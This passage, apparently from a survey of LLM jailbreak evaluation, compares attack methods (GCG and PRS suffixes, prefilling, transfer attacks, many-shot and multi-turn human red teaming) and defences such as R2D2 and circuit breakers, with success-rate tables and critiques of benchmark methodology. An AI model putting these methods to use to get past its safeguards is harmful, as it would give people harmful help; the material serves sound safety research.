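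A comparison at equal computation suits an attacker who runs an open model on rented hardware. It is less useful for commercial models, whose size is usually secret and whose users pay by the token. Prices change, so a ranking at equal cost could reverse after a price cut even if the models stayed the same. A comparison at equal time favours repeated sampling, because an attacker can send a thousand copies of a request at once, whereas an attacker using Crescendo has to wait for each reply before writing the next prompt.

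## White-box and black-box access

An attacker's options within a given budget also depend on their access to the target. Testers can run white-box attacks on open-weight models such as Llama 2 but not on closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude, where they use transfer attacks as a partial substitute. As a result, open and closed models in the same ranking have often been tested with different attacks.

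### Levels of access

There are levels of access between white-box and black-box. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public leaderboard of attacks and defences, puts attacks that need the target's output probabilities in a separate class. It doesn't allow prefilling, another kind of access, in which the attacker writes the start of the target's reply.

| What the attacker can use | What this gives them | Attack families it allows |
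|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Every internal value of the model, and the option to train it further | Gradient-based suffixes such as GCG, changes to the model itself, and everything below |
| Output probabilities | How likely each possible next token was | Suffixes found by random search, few-shot attacks that choose their examples by probability |
| The start of the reply | A reply that continues from the attacker's words | Prefilling |
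| Text only | The finished reply | Attacks driven by an attacker model, persuasion, disguise, repeated sampling, many-shot, multi-turn escalation, human red teaming |

Access to the weights is the only level that includes all the others. Two closed models can also differ in access, because a provider could return probabilities without allowing prefilling, or the reverse.

An attack that needs more access isn't always more successful. Chao and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 7B with access to its gradients, and it succeeded on 3% of 100 requests. PRS needs only output probabilities, and it succeeded on 90%. It combines a fixed template with a suffix found by random search. An attacker who has the weights can run either attack.

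### The empty cells in HarmBench

HarmBench's main table has no results for the closed models on eight attacks. Six of these use gradients to build suffixes. The other two are AutoDAN and a few-shot method that chooses its examples using the target model's output probabilities.

The table's bottom row averages each attack over whichever models it was tested on, which distorts the ranking of attacks. AutoDAN averages 52.7% and the transfer version of TAP averages 48.3%, but AutoDAN was never tested on the closed models, including three versions of Claude on which the transferred TAP prompts almost never worked. On the 21 open models tested with both attacks, the transferred prompts average slightly higher, at 54.4% to 52.8%. GCG's published average is nine points higher than that of the ordinary version of TAP, but the gap is only three points on the 19 models tested with both.

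The empty cells can also change the ranking of models. Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo appear in only eight of the 16 columns, where their mean attack success rates (ASRs) are about 22.5% and 23.4%. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, has a mean of 27.8% over those eight columns, the highest of the three. Its mean over all 16 columns is about 19%, so it seems the most robust if that figure is compared with the other models' eight-column means. The eight additional columns include six suffix attacks of the kind R2D2 was trained against.

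Ranking models by their highest ASR has the opposite bias, because that figure can rise but not fall as more attacks are added. Llama 2 7B's highest ASR is 32.5% over all 16 columns and 19.7% over the eight it shares with the closed models.

Even that 19.7% comes from GCG suffixes that Mazeika and colleagues optimised on four models at once, including Llama 2 7B, so it is not a like-for-like result. For GPT-4 or Claude, the same suffixes were a true transfer attack. The transferred TAP prompts have a similar problem, since the team prepared them against GPT-4. Without these two columns, R2D2 still has the highest mean of the three models, at 28%.

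### What a transfer attack measures

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares prompts on one model, the source, and uses them against another, the target. The attack succeeds only if the target shares the weakness that the prompts exploited in the source. A low ASR can therefore mean that the target is robust or just that it differs from the source. A high ASR is easier to interpret because the target did give harmful answers.

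Chao and colleagues point out that testing a defence with prompts prepared on an undefended model gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR, because an attacker who adapts to the defence may do better. Their results for GPT-4 show how far below the worst case such a bound can be. GCG suffixes prepared on Vicuna succeeded against GPT-4 on 4% of requests, while PRS, searching on GPT-4 itself, succeeded on 78% after about 1,000 queries on average. The two attacks also differ in method, so transfer may not explain the whole gap.

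Luo and Han compared five sets of ready-made prompts from attacks of this kind by testing them on six models, with 15 queries per request. The last row gives the result of sending the plain request 15 times. Luo and Han call the PRS prompt "Adaptive", after the title of the paper that introduced it, but in their test it is a fixed template and suffix.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
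|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 9% | 44% |
| DSN | 93% | 97% | 30% | 94% | 13% | 2% |
| GCG | 100% | 42% | 40% | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 98% | 19% | 26% | 98% | 16% | 5% |
| I-GCG | 91% | 3% | 8% | 74% | 8% | 2% |
| Plain request | 83% | 7% | 22% | 56% | 7% | 5% |

In the first two rows, Llama 2 is more robust than Claude Sonnet 4 by 42 points under PRS, but Claude is more robust by 95 points under DSN, a suffix attack related to GCG. Both models received the same requests and were scored by the same judge, and the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

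The reversal is nevertheless weak evidence about the safety training of Llama 2 and Claude. Luo and Han used five DSN suffixes, two made on Vicuna 7B and three on Llama 2 7B, both of which were also targets. Llama 2's 97% therefore comes partly from a white-box attack, while Claude faced suffixes made on models that may have little in common with it. At least two of the five GCG suffixes were also made on Llama 2.

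Llama 2's 2% attack success rate under PRS understates its vulnerability to the method, because the test used only one published suffix. When Chao and colleagues ran the PRS search directly on Llama 2, it succeeded on 90% of the same 100 requests, though with a different judge.

The attack's 44% success rate on Claude is harder to explain. Luo and Han took the PRS prompt from its developers' public code and don't name the model it was made on, so readers can't tell from their results whether Claude resembles that model. Much of the 44% comes from repeated tries, since a single try succeeded only 12% of the time.

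The two 2% results are also below the rates for plain requests, which are 7% for Llama 2 and 5% for Claude. These differences of five and three requests could be due to chance, but the ready-made prompts worked no better than asking directly.

A tester therefore has to know where the prompts came from to confirm a reversal between transfer attacks, and also has to check the requests, the judge and the size of the gaps. The DSN row is a fairer comparison without Vicuna and Llama 2. The suffixes raise the ASR over the plain request by 38 points on GPT-3.5, 8 on Llama 3 and 6 on GPT-4o, but not on Claude.

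### What predicts transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether prompts transfer better between similar models. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. StrongREJECT's judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on the source model was its mean score over the ten answers, and it counted as a success on the target model if its best score there reached 0.5.

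To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, about four fifths of the way through the network. They then listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours among these representations. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbour pairs in models A and B, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

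For example, if two models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, $m$ is 50/150, or about 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure should reflect how the models represent text in general rather than how they refuse.

For every pair of models, Angell and colleagues then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. They calculated the chance that a random prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a random prompt that failed on the second, and averaged the results for both directions. Strength on one model was never a poor predictor of success on a highly similar model. Results for less similar pairs varied widely, and some of these pairs also shared weaknesses. The relationship between similarity and prediction was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

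Models from one family tend to share training data and safety training as well as representations, so this correlation doesn't show that similar representations cause transfer. The researchers therefore trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. Similarity rose in each case. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that the imitator and the model it imitated went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. After this training, prompts that were strong against the imitator succeeded more often against the model it had imitated.

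This is better evidence, but the result may reflect how the prompts were selected. In the test that reused a fixed set of prompts, the target also stayed the same, so the extra training changed only which prompts counted as strong on the imitator. If that training also made the imitator harder to break, only the most powerful prompts would still have counted, and those would succeed more often on almost any target. This selection effect less easily explains why suffixes optimised on the imitators also transferred better than those optimised on the original models.

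*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a pretrained model's representations predict which jailbreaks will transfer to its fine-tuned versions, with about 75% accuracy or more for versions of Llama 2 7B.

If similarity matters this much, ranking closed models by transferred prompts partly ranks them by how much they differ from the source model. GPT-3.5 may be an example. Its ASR is at least 94% under four of the five attacks in Luo and Han's table, and at least two of those four used suffixes made on Vicuna. Vicuna's developers trained its original version on conversations with commercial models such as GPT-4, which resembles the imitation in Angell and colleagues' experiment. GPT-3.5 may be unusually exposed to prompts made on Vicuna, as well as less robust in general, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure its representations to check.

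### One set of rules for every attack

A threat model sets out what an attacker may do, and several teams have proposed a common one so that every attack and target follows the same rules. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, require prompts to look enough like ordinary text. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a collection of a trillion tokens. For any eight tokens in a row, $w_1$ to $w_8$, the perplexity is

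$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

where $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is the share of times that $w_n$ came next after $w_{n-1}$, with a small correction for pairs that never occurred. Rare pairs raise the perplexity, and the filter blocks a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens exceeds a limit. The team set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. Many existing filters use a language model's own probabilities, which differ from one target to the next, whereas counts give the same limit for all of them.

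Boreiko and colleagues then ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 requests from HarmBench. The filter blocked nearly all the prompts from the standard versions of GCG and PRS, but had little effect on the other three attacks, which already produce fairly natural text. A tester who used only these results would have ranked GCG and PRS last. After the researchers changed every attack to stay within the filter's limit, average success rates were close to those without the filter.

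| Attack | Average ASR without the filter | Average ASR with the filter, after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The order of the attacks is therefore the same with and without the rule, as long as the attackers can adapt to it.

The order of the models still depends on the attack. Llama 3 8B is more robust than Llama 2 7B under the adapted GCG (attack success rates of 8% and 24%) but less robust under the adapted PRS (80% and 63%). The reversal is larger between Llama 3.2 1B (0% under GCG and 81% under PRS) and Gemma 7B (14% and 45%). All four gaps are at least twice the margin of error for 300 requests, although only one judge scored the responses. Boreiko and colleagues remark that the oldest Llama models they tested are the most robust, but this holds only for Llama 2 7B under PRS. Under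 GCG, both Llama 2 models are less robust than three of the four newer ones.

These reversals can't come from unequal access, because the researchers had the weights of all ten models and applied the same rules to each. However, Gemma's lead under PRS may depend on the system prompt. Gemma often began to comply and then refused, but only with the safety prompt the researchers gave every model.

Common rules also have biases. The filter blocked 69% of HarmBench's requests when they were translated into Finnish, 29% in German, and none in Korean or Chinese. Under this rule, an attack that translates requests would look weaker or stronger depending on the language, regardless of the target's safety training.

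### Equal access or realistic access

One view is that testers should compare two models only under access that both allow. Luo and Han take this view and assume that every attacker can only send a single message and read the reply. They argue that an attack that works under these limits will also work when the attacker has more access. Such a comparison shows which model better resists a given attack, which is what a researcher studying safety training needs to know. To do it properly, the tester also has to leave out prompts that were developed on one of the models being compared.

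The other view is that testers should give each model's attackers the most access they would have in practice. For an open model, that means the weights, including the option to fine-tune the model further. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, which is why Angell and colleagues mixed refusals into their harmless training data. Comparing models this way shows how easily someone could get harmful help from each one after its release, which a developer needs to know before deciding whether to publish the weights. Few published tests give attackers this much access. Boreiko and colleagues, for example, allow access to the weights but bar prefilling, although anyone who has downloaded a model can control how its replies begin.

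A realistic comparison is less useful for studying safety training. If fine-tuning removes most refusals from any open model, all open models will rank close together at the bottom, and the ranking will mainly reflect which models have public weights. For closed models, the results also depend on any filters around them.

Which model ranks as more robust can depend on how much access the attacker has. In Chao and colleagues' results, PAIR, which needs only the model's text output, never succeeds against Llama 2 7B but succeeds against GPT-4 on 34% of requests. PRS, which also uses output probabilities, reverses the order, succeeding on 90% of requests against Llama 2 and 78% against GPT-4. It also needed fewer queries on Llama 2, with an average of 25 compared with about 1,000 on GPT-4.

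A company that runs an open model on its own servers can still face white-box attacks, even though its users see only text. An attacker can download the same weights, develop a white-box attack on their own copy and send the finished prompt to the company's service. Because the two models are the same, the prompt should work about as well on the service as it did on the attacker's copy, unless the company has added filters or fine-tuned the model further.

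## Many-shot, multi-turn and human attacks

Attackers who can only send text and read the replies can still write a very long prompt or hold a long conversation. But many attacks in common benchmarks send one short prompt and stop at the reply, so a model that ranks well against them may still be weak against a person who argues with it for half an hour.

### Human red teamers against four defences

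Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B against human and automated attacks for Scale AI in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. RR and LAT act on the model's internal activations, DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to answer, and CYGNET is a closed model from Gray Swan. Professional red teamers tried 240 HarmBench requests on each model through a chat window. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, all of them single-turn.

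| Defence | Human red teamers | Any of the automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

In some ways, the human attackers had far more resources than the automated attacks. Up to three people could try each request for 30 minutes each, sending as many messages as time allowed and choosing among three temperatures. Most had already tested at least three leading models before those models were released. The automated attacks ran at HarmBench's default settings, though two of them could use the model's weights and gradients, which the people could not.

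Scoring was slightly stricter for human attacks, which counted as successful only if the red teamer, a reviewer and GPT-4o all agreed. Automated attacks needed only one person and GPT-4o to agree. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, so the human success rates are probably a little low. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, and the gap might well be smaller in a test at equal cost.

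Unequal budgets matter less for comparing the defences with each other, because each one went through the same human procedure. RR was the most robust against both human and automated attacks, followed by LAT and then DERTA. People broke 57 more requests on LAT than on RR (181 and 124), but the automated attacks broke only four more (24 and 20), which could easily be chance. Attacks that succeed this rarely can't show which of two models is more robust.

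CYGNET looks safer than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often, by 19 percentage points. That difference is larger than the margin of error, which is about nine points. The automated comparison is less reliable because Li and colleagues took CYGNET's 0% attack success rates from its developers' own paper, which covers only three of the six attacks and may have used a different system prompt. RR's highest rate on those three attacks is 5.4%, so a small difference in set-up could account for the gap.

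Human red teaming also varies by target. The red teamers labelled each success with its main tactic, and 111 of the 211 successes on DERTA came mainly from asking directly, compared with 26 of 181 on LAT. One red teamer reported that a favourite trick from CYGNET hardly ever worked on LAT. The human column therefore compares the weakest point people found in each defence. This helps a buyer judge how a model will hold up, but it is less useful for showing which weaknesses two models share.

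About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. The extra turns may not have been necessary, because the red teamers were allowed multiple turns and had no reason to look for a single prompt that worked.

### Is a conversation just more tries?

Each new turn gives the attacker more context to work with and another chance to succeed. The extra chances would raise the success rate even if the model had no access to earlier turns. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks is equivalent to that of extra tries.

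Extra tries can produce gaps as large as those people report. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed the attacker's messages from the human conversations that Li and colleagues had collected, changing nothing between tries. On Llama 3.1 8B, 48.8% of the conversations succeeded on the first try, 71.9% within five tries and 77.5% within ten, so repetition alone added about 29 points. The judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier that agreed with human labels 93% of the time in a separate check on the same model.

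The same problem affects comparisons among multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that one attack may beat another because it writes better prompts, makes better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or has a larger search budget.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) examined when in a conversation attacks succeed. An attacker model pursued each of five harmful goals in one conversation with each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, for a total of 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Four attacks succeeded, three of them in the first round. In the other, GPT-5.2 refused, then complied in the second round after the attacker reframed the request. In most of the failed conversations, the target model settled into firm refusals by the later rounds.

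Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that four successes are too few to support a general claim. The design favoured successes in early rounds. The attacker model had trained only on single-turn examples and tended to drift from its goal in long conversations. Each conversation also ended at its first success, so only the harder requests were left for later rounds. The attacker refused three times to write a prompt, each time when targeting Gemini, which made that model look slightly more robust than it was.

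By contrast, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safety was almost complete in the opening turns, began to fall around the third or fourth, and had fallen to roughly 45% by the eleventh. All the tested models showed this pattern. In this study, conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so later turns included the cases that were easy to break as well as the hard ones.

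Extra tries alone would not produce this decline, because they raise the chance of at least one success over the whole conversation but don't change the chance at each turn. In the longest conversations, the simulated user's messages also became safer, but the model's replies did not improve correspondingly, which suggests that the earlier exchanges were still affecting them. The study doesn't establish that accumulated context is the only cause.

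### The same content in one turn or several

A fairer test gives both formats the same words and one try each. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They disguised requests with a word-substitution code, sent each one either as a single prompt or in pieces over several turns, and labelled the responses by hand. On average, the single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split versions 24.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

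The average hides differences between models. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus in either format, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single prompt and none only when split. Testing only single prompts would therefore have missed many of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, but none of those that worked on GPT-3.5.

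Part of this comes from a model's ability to understand the prompts rather than from its safety training. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single prompts but only 16.7% of the split ones, and a model can't give a harmful answer to a question it hasn't decoded. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only cases where a model understood both versions, nearly all the differences in outcome were attacks that worked only when split.

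The numbers are also small. Gibbs and colleagues tested 382 prompts across the eight models, running each version once. The Opus percentages are consistent with five attacks that worked only in one format and one that worked only in the other, out of 12 successes. If that is the true count, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five. The results make it plausible that models differ in which format they handle worse, but the test needs repeating with a larger sample.

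*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) merged each of the 537 human conversations from Li and colleagues' study into a single prompt, using three fixed formats. The table shows how often each version succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Target model | Original conversation | Each of the three single-prompt formats | Best of the three for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
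| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's main claim, that single prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points, comes from the last column, where the single prompts get three tries and the conversation gets one. With one try each, neither approach is better overall. All three single-prompt formats do worse than the conversation on Llama-3-70B and better on Mistral-7B.

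The merged prompts also tend to get less complete answers. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and format, a smaller share of responses received the highest possible harm score than with the conversation. On GPT-4o-mini, that share fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%.

Changing the format has little effect on the ranking of the four models. Llama-3-70B is the most robust and GPT-4o the second most robust in every format. Only Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini swap places, in third and fourth. GPT-4o-mini is less robust by eight points in conversation, and Mistral-7B by nearly six points under one of the single-prompt formats. Both gaps exceed the margin of about four points, but the swap disappears when only responses with the highest score count, because GPT-4o-mini then has the higher rate in both cases (31.7% against 13.6% for Mistral-7B in conversation, and 15.6% against 12.7% as a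 single prompt).

Red teamers had written these conversations against the four defended models, so both formats were transfer attacks in this test, and no attacker was adapting to the target's replies. Ha and colleagues therefore show that the format of a finished attack matters less than it seemed, but a live conversation may still give an attacker an advantage.

Song and colleagues report a much larger advantage for conversations. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, and the gap between these and single prompts grew with the number of turns. In one category of harm, the success rate was 44.8 points higher for six-turn conversations than for single prompts. But the single prompts came from a different generator, ADV-LLM, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more turns from differences in prompt quality. The team also kept only scripts that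 had already worked on its test models. It then picked out the five categories where single prompts had done worst, and those low scores would probably rise if the test were repeated.

In the same data, a model's robustness ranking in scripted conversations can depend on which judge scores the responses. DeepSeek-R1-7B was the least robust of five models when scored by Llama Guard, with a first-try ASR of 83.3%, but the most robust when scored by a GPT judge, with 26.6%. People agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of that model's responses and with the GPT judge on only 13%. The GPT judge flagged none of the responses that people considered harmless, so it must have missed most of those they considered harmful. Llama Guard flagged 60% of the responses that people considered harmless.

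Conversations have no general advantage over single prompts when both get the same number of tries and the same content. Differences between models may remain, but the evidence for them comes from small or prewritten tests. An experiment that gave skilled red teamers the same number of messages in both formats, either continuing one conversation or starting a new one with each message, would settle much of the disagreement.

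### Many-shot attacks and the power law

In a many-shot attack, the attacker sends a single prompt containing an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers many harmful requests, followed by the attacker's real request. Each question-and-answer pair is a "shot". Because the attacker sends only one query, extra tries can't explain the attack's success. Standard chat apps don't let users insert such a dialogue directly, so the basic version needs API access.

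*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how the attack improves with the number of shots. On Claude 2.0, it didn't work with five shots but worked consistently with 256. On a set of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 shots were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B to adopt the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers, which reveals progress even when the attack still nearly always fails. For $n$ shots, the average followed

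$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. $C$ sets the height of the curve when there are few shots, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as shots are added, and $K$ is the level it approaches. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with an intercept set by $C$ and a slope set by $\alpha$.

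Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent $\alpha$. The trained model was less likely to give a harmful answer to a short prompt, but each further shot helped the attacker as much as before. If training changes $C$ to $C'$, an attacker who needed $n$ shots now needs

$$n' = n\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, for example, doubling $C$ means the attacker needs 16 times as many shots. This is an obstacle if the model accepts only short prompts, but it matters less as context windows grow.

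Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten shots, and tested them on attacks of up to 30. Again, the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same. They found similar power laws on harmless tasks in which a model learns from examples in the prompt. This suggests the attack relies on an ability that users want, which would make it hard to train away.

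Differences in the two parameters can also change how models rank. Suppose $K$ is zero, model A has $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and model B has $C = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.25$. With one shot, the values are 8 for A and 4 for B, so A is more robust. At 16 shots, both are 2. At 256 shots, A's value is 0.5 and B's is 1, so B is more robust. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have larger exponents, so such a change in rank is possible, but they don't report one between two models.

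The many-shot results weaken Claude 2's near-dominance in HarmBench. On HarmBench's requests, the many-shot attack succeeded more often against the same model, Claude 2.0, than any of the benchmark's own attacks did. Much of the model's lead depended on which attacks the benchmark left out.

A simple change to the prompt can still be an effective defence. Adding a warning before and after a 205-shot prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% on requests involving deception, while adding examples of refusals lowered it only to 54%. The researchers didn't measure how much the warning affected the model's usefulness.

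### Can training flatten the curve?

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more hopeful result by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. The slope became much flatter and on some datasets disappeared. This also happened with two sets of harmful requests that weren't used in training. At the longest prompts tested, the original model often complied, while the fine-tuned model almost never did. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

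Differences in the length of the training attacks may explain the disagreement with Anil and colleagues. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of 8 to 65 shots and tested on up to 48, which is within the training range. Anil and colleagues tested at up to three times their longest training attack. The models also differed, and neither team has tried the other's method on its own model.

Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that one of their datasets would start to break the fine-tuned model again at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens. They treat this as out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. If the estimate is right, an attacker could reach that point with a prompt a quarter of that length.

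Kim and colleagues tested several Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests. The ASR often rose early, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length, so it didn't follow a simple power law. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, which is hard to explain if the model is only copying a pattern of harmful answers.

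The two sets of results may reflect different weaknesses. Kim and colleagues' main prompts opened with an instruction meant to defeat refusal. When the prompts opened with an ordinary safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompts were very long. Kim and colleagues also counted successful attacks, whereas Anil and colleagues measured probabilities. An attack can become steadily more likely to succeed on average without the success rate on 50 requests rising at every step.

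A ranking based on results at one prompt length may not hold at another. Kim and colleagues found that when they filled the prompt with ordinary prose, most models had a weak point at a moderate length, but Qwen-2.5-7B had one only at the maximum. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which tested models working as agents on long tasks, found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the context grew and that some models refused more. The models had also become much worse at the tasks by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even when the developer advertised a window of over a million. A model that refuses more at that length may have become more cautious or may have lost track of what the user asked, and it's impossible to tell which from the refusal rate alone.

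## Training experiments: defences built against one attack and tested on others

When two finished models rank differently under two attacks, outsiders usually can't tell what each developer's safety data contained. In training experiments, the researchers know what data they used, so they can measure how far the resulting robustness extends to attacks that were not used in training.

### R2D2: training against GCG

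R2D2, the HarmBench model that resists GCG but not TAP, is the clearest case. GCG adjusts its suffix until the target is likely to begin its answer with a chosen compliant opening. Mazeika and colleagues penalised the model whenever such a suffix worked. If $x$ is the request with its suffix, $t$ is the compliant opening and $t_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed refusal, two of the training losses are

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p(t \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(t_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

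The away loss is 2.3 if a suffix raises the probability of the compliant opening to 90%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 10%. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

GCG took about 20 minutes to write one suffix for a model of this size, which was too slow to start afresh at every training step. The team therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 steps, they drew eight prompts, improved them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updated the model. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

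Zephyr 7B is a close comparison because it has the same base model and its developers used similar code, but it had no training against GCG. It isn't an exact control, because it also went through preference training.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (bare request) | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreak templates posted online | 66.0% | 13.6% |
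| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The drop under TAP is within the margin of error for 400 requests, so the training may not have helped against TAP. Vicuna 7B, which had no adversarial training, is more robust to TAP than R2D2.

R2D2 complies with 14.2% of bare requests, but with only 5.5% when GCG adds a suffix. For requests that come with background text, the rates are 48% and 21%, and suffixes optimised on other models never work. These lower rates under attack suggest that R2D2 learned, in part, to refuse requests because they contain odd strings. That doesn't help against TAP, whose prompts are readable English.

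R2D2 must have learned more than this, because it also refuses bare requests and posted templates far more often than Zephyr does, and those contain no odd strings. It remains weak mainly against prompts that an attacker model has reworded for the particular request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several different attacks at once. SafeRL did worse than the original Qwen3-4B under GCG, which suggests that training only on natural-language attacks can leave a model weak against odd strings.

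### Circuit breakers: disrupting the harmful answer

A defence could avoid this dependence on the attack by targeting the answer instead of the prompt. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) builds on the idea that a model passes through similar internal states when it writes a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Its main method, representation rerouting, trains the model to leave those states.

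It uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often without the requests, so that the model can't avoid the lesson by refusing. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, some refusals. If $h$ is the original model's internal state on a piece of text and $h'$ is the new model's state on the same text, the losses are

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h, h')\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h' \rVert_2$$

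On harmful text, the rerouting loss falls to zero when the model's new state is at right angles to the old one. The model usually can't continue the answer coherently from that new state. On ordinary text, the retain loss keeps the state where it was. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

Zou and colleagues compared the result with R2D2 under the same attacks.

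| Attack | Mistral 7B Instruct | R2D2 | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Multilingual | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP (transferred) | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |

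R2D2 has slightly lower attack success rates than the rerouted Mistral under GCG and the multilingual attack, but both differences would be within the margin of error even with all 400 of HarmBench's text requests. Rerouting leads by 37 percentage points under PAIR, 51 under the transferred TAP prompts and 42 under prefilling, so it is clearly the broader defence. However, the attacks weren't entirely new to it, because the rerouting team chose the method's settings using ready-made HarmBench attack prompts for a separate set of requests, though it didn't train on them.

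The improvement is still uneven. Of the nine attacks that Zou and colleagues ran, PAIR is the most successful against the rerouted Mistral, though it succeeds much less often than against R2D2, where it was also among the more effective attacks. Robustness also depends on the training content. When the researchers trained separate versions of Llama 3 on each of six categories of harm, every version resisted requests in its own category well, but its robustness in other categories depended on how similar they were to that one. Training on cybercrime carried over less well than training on broader categories.

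Zou and colleagues limit their claim to single-turn conversations, and Scale AI's human red teamers later jailbroke the rerouted Llama 3 on about half of their requests. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate with a stronger white-box attack on the input embeddings.

### Latent adversarial training

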